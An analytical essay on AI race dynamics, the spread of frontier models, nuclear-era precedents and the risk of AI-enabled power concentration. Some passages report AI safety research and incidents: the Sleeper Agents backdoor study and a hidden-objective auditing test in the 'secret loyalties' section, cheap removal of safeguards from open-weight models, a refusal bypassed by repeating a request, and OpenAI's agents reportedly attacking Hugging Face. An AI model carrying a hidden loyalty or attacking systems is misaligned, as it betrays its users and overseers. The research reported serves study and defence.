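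### States, unequal firms and rivals abroad

A leader and a laggard have different reasons to be careful, though most of these models treat developers as equals. When the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With full enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 20%, and a lead of 0.8 gives 80%. A developer that is far ahead can be careful without being overtaken, but the leads of late 2026 are narrow and allow little caution.

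*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal strength that must each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C, even a state that was certain to win could expect only 0.85 − 0.15 × C from racing, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7. Both states pause out of self-interest when C is high enough, and both race when it is low. In between, they may need to trust each other in order to pause, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

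Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but their affiliation doesn't affect the logic. The argument depends on whether a pause removes the danger or leaves the rival to create it. It also depends on what governments believe, because a state that underestimates C may race when a pause would serve it better.

States may also overestimate what they would gain by finishing first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that solving alignment would remove only one of several dangers. People could still misuse AI, smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe, and AI systems that follow instructions could gradually take over from people. Finishing first would therefore not end the risk, although models with a single finish line imply that it would.

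These omissions matter most for a national merger, where the two models give opposite results. Suppose three equal American labs and one Chinese lab are racing, and the United States merges its three, leaving two labs in the race. In Gan's model, the merger lowers the risk from 81% to 53%. In Polborn's, with v at 0.1 and d at 30, it raises the risk from 35% to 42%, because two rivals are the worst case.

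The merger could also increase enmity. Companies in one country share laws, investors and often former colleagues, whereas the remaining rivals would be two national projects with military uses in mind. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's simplest case, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1, so a merger that halved the number of teams and doubled their enmity would not reduce the danger. A merged project might still be safer if pooling its resources gave it a long lead, but that lead could also provoke a preventive attack.

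In Gan's model, most of the risk comes from adding a second developer. The risk is 6% when a single decision-maker sets the pace, 53% with two rivals and 81% with four. A government can remove the rivals within its own borders, but it can't reduce the number of developers to one on its own while another country is close behind.

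## How models and know-how spread

A government that limited frontier AI to one or two developers would still have to stop others from catching up. States have kept the number of nuclear powers low for eighty years, largely by controlling scarce fissile material. AI has no exact equivalent, and its capabilities can spread in several ways that nuclear weapons could not.

### Why the bomb spread slowly

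In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. By the end of 1974, seven did. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built them since, but South Africa dismantled its six bombs, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states today.

The difficulty of getting fissile material held other countries back, not a lack of know-how. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public sources, and experts thought their design would work. Getting the fissile material would have been harder, because natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope a bomb needs and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The early enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city, which made them difficult to build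 and even more difficult to hide.

Few countries could supply the equipment, so they were able to agree on controls. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and drew up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards.

Supply controls explain only part of the low number of nuclear-armed states. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach count roughly thirty countries that have had plants able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and most of them never built a bomb. Some relied on an ally's weapons, and many accepted the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Companies have no comparable reason to give up frontier AI, which they can sell, so limits on its spread would have to rely much more on supply controls.

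### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how to get around supply controls. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco. This European company enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that need far less space and power than older enrichment plants. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan then bought what it needed piece by piece, often as components that also had civilian uses.

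From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A middleman in Dubai ordered centrifuge parts from a Malaysian manufacturer, which later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, a ship was carrying thousands of these parts to Libya when American and British intelligence agencies had it diverted to Italy. Khan confessed on television four months later.

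Even with stolen designs and willing suppliers, his customers made slow progress. Pakistan took about ten years to become able to build a bomb. Iran bought its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and did not enrich uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. Libya paid tens of millions of dollars and had mostly crates of parts when it gave up its program. The controls delayed the use of the technology by a decade or two, though they did not keep it secret.

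Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them from cloud providers abroad. Access to chips also limits who can train a frontier model much more than who can run one.

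### Theft, imitation and falling costs

Stealing a model's weights is the fastest way to acquire it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The thief can then run it on a single large server. Two early leaks came from people who had been given access. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

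A developer needs only an account with a rival to ask its better model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice often loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. In July 2026 the director of the White House science office said Moonshot might have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

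Distillation needs little data. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 came close to it on a mathematics test (94.3% against 97.3%) but fell further behind on hard science questions (62.1% against 71.5%). A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8% on the science questions, where guessing would get 25%. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it. A developer can guard against distillation by keeping its best model private, but it then loses the sales.

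Researchers take know-how with them when they change jobs, and California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Staff also move towards the richest companies, which pay more. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A new employer still has to run its own experiments and train its own model, so turning a recruit's know-how into a model takes months at best.

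Published research spreads at a similar speed. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months even though OpenAI had published little about how it worked. Once rivals know that something can be done, they know where to focus their effort, and a company can't hide that it can be done while selling the product. Publication might end the race between developers, as in Gan's model, but it would also help outsiders catch up.

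The computing power needed to reach any given level of capability is falling. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Such models can run on home computers, which export controls on data-centre chips do not cover.

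Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't compete fully at the frontier. Chip controls might therefore keep the number of frontier developers low, while more and more organisations follow a few months behind. A model that is a few months behind can still do harm, just as a bomb of 1945 design can still destroy a city.

### How far behind the open models are

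The delay before the public can download a given capability depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Most estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models in general ability. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) uses an index that combines many tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index and finds a slightly longer lag for the first months of 2026. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

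The lag also depends on when someone measures it. Raschka found a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. It had been 64 days when the model's weights came out a month earlier, and it grew because no better open-weight model had appeared since.

Familiar tests may overstate the progress of models that are catching up, since distilled models often do well on the skills their makers targeted and worse elsewhere. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a set of unusual tasks and found in 2025 that open-weight models had not matched o1 after eleven months.

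Hacking ability shows how quickly a dangerous skill spreads. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened since July.

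General test scores are a poor guide to a model's hacking skill, as Kimi K3 showed. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit a known flaw. The best American models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

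These lags are all backward-looking, but one can also ask how long a laggard will take to reach today's best, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Defenders need an answer to this second question, which requires a forecast. One recent case suggests about five months. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. This is limited evidence, because the developer competes with Z.ai and building exploits is only one part of hacking.

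### Guarding one project or several

If governments merged the leading developers, there would be fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, weighs this against the stronger and earlier attacks a merged project might attract. Some weaknesses also grow with an organisation's size, such as the number of employees a spy could recruit or blackmail. Forethought finds it unclear whether a merger would make theft less likely overall, but thinks it would protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which would have more reason to try.

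If each of five equally advanced companies independently had a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. Any of the stolen models would be close to the best in the world. Together, these points are a good argument for a merger. But a thief who robbed the merged project would also get the combined research of all five companies, and if the project had a two-year lead, one theft could eliminate most of that lead.

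The Manhattan Project leaked even though it was a single project under military security, and its managers divided the work so that few people understood the whole. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, in 1949, closely copied it. The Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A state that stole a model's weights could use the model without a comparable step, although it would need many chips to use it on a large scale.

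Companies have admitted that they can't stop the most capable thieves. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were meant to stop most criminal groups, but not states or sophisticated insiders. One measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte would take about nine days to copy instead of two hours, which would give security staff more time to notice the theft. In a 2024 RAND study, Sella Nevo and colleagues argued that protecting weights against the most capable states would probably require government help.

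Theft of secrets can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2024, American prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and software over about a year. He was secretly working with Chinese companies during that period.

A government could provide much of this help without a merger, by setting security standards for several companies and lending them its own experts. Forethought notes that the companies might accept strict rules in order to run a very profitable business. No amount of security would prevent distillation through ordinary customer accounts or stop another developer from publishing its own weights.

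### Why spread matters most for misuse

The spread of models and know-how narrows the leader's advantage, which lowers the risk of a seizure of power or a preventive attack. It also adds organisations that might lose control of a system, though they mostly work with capabilities that the leaders have already tried. It more clearly raises the risk of misuse, because one malicious user is enough to cause harm and each open release reaches people whom no company has screened.

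A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor or ban its users. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users with the weights can remove that training. House Homeland Security Committee investigators put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model at a few thousand dollars. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, UK AISI got it to comply by repeating the request a few times, without needing to remove its safeguards.

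Open-weight models can already be used for some cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break through, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

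A lag of four to seven months may be enough for well-run organisations to fix their most serious software flaws, though hospitals and power companies may need longer. It is much too short for a country to develop and stockpile vaccines against diseases that an AI model might help someone create.

### The case for open weights

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replied that attackers move faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The example supports Delangue's view that good tools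 help defenders, but a closed developer could also have supplied them. Openness matters most to defenders whom a closed developer would refuse, or who can't send confidential data to another company.

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more thoroughly than one they reach through a developer's website. They can study its internal workings, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without asking permission. UK AISI relies on this kind of access for some of its safety research. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have it for OpenAI's unreleased model.

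Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies. A developer can raise the price of a closed model, change its behaviour or withdraw it, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. That protects users from a company that wants to exploit a monopoly, though they will still lack any newer models the company keeps to itself. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

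These benefits come mostly from models already behind the frontier, so a developer could preserve many of them by delaying the release of weights until defenders have had time to prepare. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install a fix, and users can remove the safeguards anyway. A longer delay would help only if other developers of similar models waited too.

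Whether the open releases continue depends heavily on Beijing. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Companies can also change their policies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. The Chinese company Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success.

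### American firms and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies already use the models widely because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

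The investigation's examples show how hard this use is to measure. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so their use would not appear in sales figures.

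Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the models to equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. They think the models will be harder to trace, because companies can modify and rename them. They also warn that China is giving the models away to create dependence, and that products built on a model may reflect its developer's priorities. The comparison is limited, because Airbnb can keep running its copy of Qwen if Alibaba changes its terms, and the committees accept that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. Hidden faults in a model's behaviour are a more serious worry, because ordinary tests may not find them.

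*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs made twelve recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a record of which models a product contains, and building an American open-weight alternative. An American alternative might make American firms less dependent on China, but it would add another source of capable models that anyone can download, and criminals or terrorists could use them as easily as Chinese ones.

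## What a single developer could do with its power

Limiting the spread of frontier models leaves them with whoever already has them. The strongest argument against concentrating them in one developer is that nobody could check that developer's power. Even if it never raced or had a serious accident, it might be able to take over a country, because nobody else would have AI good enough to expose or resist it. The nearest precedent is the United States, which was the only nuclear power for four years.

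### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States got surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from its first test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

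The American arsenal was tiny. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* notes that the United States had used all its finished bombs by the end of August 1945, with one more plutonium core on the way. Figures that the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982 show nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. All were unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. President Truman did not learn how few there were until April 1947. Soviet leaders probably had a fair idea of the number, because Klaus Fuchs had told them how fast the Americans were producing bomb material.

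Even a large attack might not have won a war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

The monopoly still gave the United States some advantage. The country cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years, yet felt able to promise in 1949 to defend western Europe. Soviet forces never shot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American bomb probably made Stalin more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated.

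Nobody can be sure how much of Stalin's caution came from the bomb, since his country had just lost some 27 million people. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) warns that the standard account of the bomb's role in American strategy is often incomplete or wrong, partly because the people who wrote it lacked key archives. The narrower conclusion that the monopoly did not let Washington dictate to Moscow seems safe, because the Soviets defied Washington publicly.

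The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how forecasts of its end shaped policy across government, the military and science, and how the Soviet test still surprised everyone, even people whose forecasts had been roughly right. A CIA estimate dated three weeks after the test gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet test.

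### Why a monopoly on AI could be worth more

Atomic bombs can destroy cities, but they couldn't have replaced the millions of soldiers and officials the United States would have needed to rule the Soviet Union. AI that could do most human work might replace those people. It could also design weapons and help build its own successor, and each extra copy would need only the computing power to run it.

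80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that many people expect the leading AI projects to be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade, each thinking many times faster than a person. By comparison, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. If the forecast about AI is even roughly right, four years would be a very long time for one developer to hold a monopoly.

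The bomb also gave Truman no extra power over Americans, because he could not use it at home without destroying much of what he governed. But AI is at least as useful at home as abroad, for watching opponents or replacing officials who object. The nuclear monopoly is therefore a weak guide to what a monopoly on AI would allow, though it is better evidence about restraint. Some officers wanted a preventive war, but the United States did not start one. Congress transferred the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian commission in 1946, and voters could have removed Truman in 1948.

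### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Rulers depend on people who can refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones and AI officials would carry out such an order unless someone had trained them not to. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar treat the loss of this human check as one of the main ways AI could help a small group take power.

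People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people's interests largely because they needed people's participation. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Adding developers would not help much, because competition drives the process. Organisations that keep people in important roles lose out to those that replace them with AI.

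Having several developers can make a deliberate coup harder or easier, depending on whether the plotter needs all of them. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of refusing to supply him, a sole developer has a 90% chance of stopping him. If there are five developers and he needs only one of them, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how easily a government can replace a supplier. The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, so the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Within hours OpenAI had made an agreement with the department, which OpenAI said contained similar limits. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

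A ruler's opponents are more likely to have access to capable AI if there are several developers than if there is only one. If courts, state governments, journalists and rival parties can buy AI about as good as the ruler's, they can use it to investigate him and organise against him. A sole developer that sided with the ruler could quickly cut them all off.

### Systems that secretly serve one person

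A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while working for somebody else. If a government ran its army and police on such a model, whoever held its loyalty could seize power without winning over any soldiers. Cotra compares this to a government staffed entirely by foreign double agents.

Hidden behaviour of this general kind is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A loyalty that guided a model through a long plot would be much more complicated, but a developer's AI might help to design it and pass it on to the next model it helped to train.

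Forethought thinks a single project could probably install a secret loyalty with less risk of discovery, because fewer independent people would have the skill to find it. But skill may not be enough without access to the model's weights and training data. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with that access succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only send the model questions and read its answers, which is normally the most a competitor can do.

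Several developers would more reliably limit the damage from a model's secret loyalty than detect it. If three companies each ran a third of a country's military systems, a plotter who had corrupted one company's model would still face the other two. With more companies, more people could plant a secret loyalty, but each would gain much less by it.

### Keeping the best model in-house

Cotra's scenario, in which a company turns a lead of a few months into power over a state, depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If progress ran at 20 times its present speed, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate.

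The company would also have to use that lead without its government stepping in. The police can enter a company's offices, its data centres depend on the public grid, and its staff may leak information. The British East India Company is an encouraging precedent. The historian William Dalrymple writes that by 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army. It conquered much of India but never overpowered Britain. Parliament placed it under growing control from 1773 and took over its territories in 1858. That process took 85 years, whereas in Cotra's fastest scenarios a government might have months, and it might have to rely on the company's own AI to learn what was happening.

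Competition normally pushes a company to sell its best product, because if it keeps a model to itself, its customers go to a rival. That pressure works only while a rival is close, and a company might give up a year's sales if it expected to gain far more by using the model internally. Cotra doubts that anyone could keep several companies exactly even at the critical time, even setting aside the problem that evenly matched companies race each other.

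Besides the rule that companies must sell any model they use internally, she proposes that they train their models to obey the law instead of the company. They would also need internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training a model to do otherwise, and outsiders to verify all this. A law-abiding model would defend well against a rogue company, but poorly against a head of government who controlled the legislature and could change the law first.

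### Merging with the government

A developer could gain power by working closely with a head of government, without having to overpower the state. Forethought points out that a president has limited time, which five AI companies would have to share, while a single national project wouldn't have to compete with other AI companies for it. The project could draw on the state's money, secrets and legal powers, and the president would have the best AI in the world working for him, so each would become less able to restrain the other.

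With several developers, a president who wanted AI for an illegitimate purpose would have to find a willing partner, and the companies that refused could warn the public, though they might not dare to. A senior defence official said he would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market flotation lists its clashes with the government as a possible source of wider disruption to its business, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). A company facing that risk has a reason to comply the next time the government asks.

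### A 23% estimate

In the post *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous researcher nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thought there was a 56% chance of both assumptions holding, for example, would get about 13% (0.56 × 23%), plus the chance that a small group takes control if either assumption fails.

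Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government working with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

These numbers are best read as one careful person's opinion. They come from nonplus's intuition, combined with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. Breaking a guess into steps can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence and can magnify errors. If a takeover needs three things to happen and each has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 2.7%, but at 50% each it is 12.5%. Few people could say with confidence which of those inputs is closer to the truth for something that has never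 happened, and nonplus gives wide ranges around the figures.

The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, since others can check the reason for it. It also suggests a limit to how much having more companies can reduce the risk. Even if having several equally advanced companies removed every route led only by a company head, the risk would still be about 15% by nonplus's figures. Having more companies might reduce that further by making it harder for a president to get hold of all the best AI. But if dividing development among companies slowed the democracies down, it might raise the chance that an autocracy overtook them.

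The 8% figure depends heavily on governments noticing in time. In Cotra's scenario they don't, so anyone who expects very fast progress should assign the company routes a higher probability.

### One person inside the organisation

The number of organisations differs from the number of people who can make a fatal decision. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in the United States no law requires the president to get anyone else's agreement before ordering their use.

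The rule that only the US president can order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman learned that another bomb would be ready within about a week, and he ordered that nobody drop it without his express authority. This put the generals under civilian control but didn't require the president to get anyone else's consent. In the 1970s, the air force removed Harold Hering, a major training to launch missiles, from duty after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

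A US president needs officers to carry out a nuclear strike, and they may refuse an order that is plainly illegal, while a chief executive needs only a few engineers to release a model, and eventually perhaps only AI agents. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't overrule him. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said its board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had power because the company could not work without them, and they would lose that power if AI did their jobs.

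Requiring a second person's approval inside each organisation may matter more than the number of organisations. Suppose each organisation's leader has a 1% chance of making a catastrophic decision over some period. The risk is then 1% with one organisation and 4.9% with five. If each of the five leaders also needs the consent of a second person who independently makes the same mistake 1% of the time, the risk falls to 0.05%, about a twentieth of the risk from one organisation whose leader can act alone.

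But the second person has to be hard to replace. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. A chief executive who appoints the safety committee and can dismiss its members could do much the same by replacing those who refuse to approve a decision.

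### Replies to the argument against concentration

Several companies may amount to fewer independent powers, because they can collude, especially if they share investors or all expect to gain from the same government's favour. If they are in one country, its government can give them all the same order. A developer that a president can't command would limit him, but it would probably have to be in another country. A strong foreign developer, however, brings back the danger of a race between states.

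Defenders of a single project also argue that a monopoly under strict control may be safer than a few companies under none. This seems right, since a project that courts and legislators could inspect might well be less dangerous than three companies that each obeyed their founder. Forethought agrees that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. But it asks what would stop a single project from ignoring its safeguards once it had enormous power. Competing companies have to sell access to their AI to survive, whereas a monopoly would sell access only as long as its rules required it to. Competition can end too, if one company buys the others or pulls far ahead of them.

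A more philosophical reply is that tyranny, unlike extinction, may end. Past dictatorships have fallen to revolts, lost wars or succession disputes. But AI could make tyranny much more durable, because loyal systems don't grow old or change sides. If a tyranny has a 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 500 years is less than 1%. If AI reduced the yearly chance of ending to 0.1%, the chance of lasting 500 years would be about 61%.

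The strength of this reply depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose merging the developers would cut the risk of extinction from misaligned AI by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, but raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 5% to 10%. The merger would then be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than 40% as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction started at 50%, the same proportional cut would lower it to 40%, and the merger would be worthwhile even if tyranny were nearly twice as bad as extinction.

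Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this very uncertain. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say a higher estimate could change their conclusion.

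## Arrangements between one developer and many

Forethought compares one Western project with several, but governments can also change who owns the most dangerous equipment, who approves its use and who inspects it. The United States proposed such changes for nuclear technology less than a year after Hiroshima.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American advisers led by David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. They thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough, because a reactor built for electricity also produces plutonium, and inspectors would have to guess what each country meant to do with it. If the authority alone could lawfully enrich uranium, any country caught enriching it would be breaking the rules, whatever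 reason it gave. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a country that seized the ones on its own soil would not gain a monopoly.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June. He added penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed a version of the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

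The two sides disagreed about inspection and the veto, but the order of the steps was perhaps the hardest problem. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would have mapped Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Each side would have had to trust the other when it was most exposed, which is the commitment problem again. Stalin may also have been unwilling, on any terms, to stop the all-out bomb programme he had ordered in August 1945.

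An international authority that owned the world's largest data centres would face the same problem. If it worked, no country would have to fear a rival's AI programme, so countries would race less and have less reason to launch a preventive attack. But the leading country would keep its researchers' knowledge after handing over the machines, and it could hide a copy of its best model far more easily than a stock of bombs. The authority would also hold a monopoly, so its members would need a way to stop whoever controlled it from abusing that power.

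### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, left national programmes in place and was meant to limit the number of countries with the bomb. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the IAEA. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

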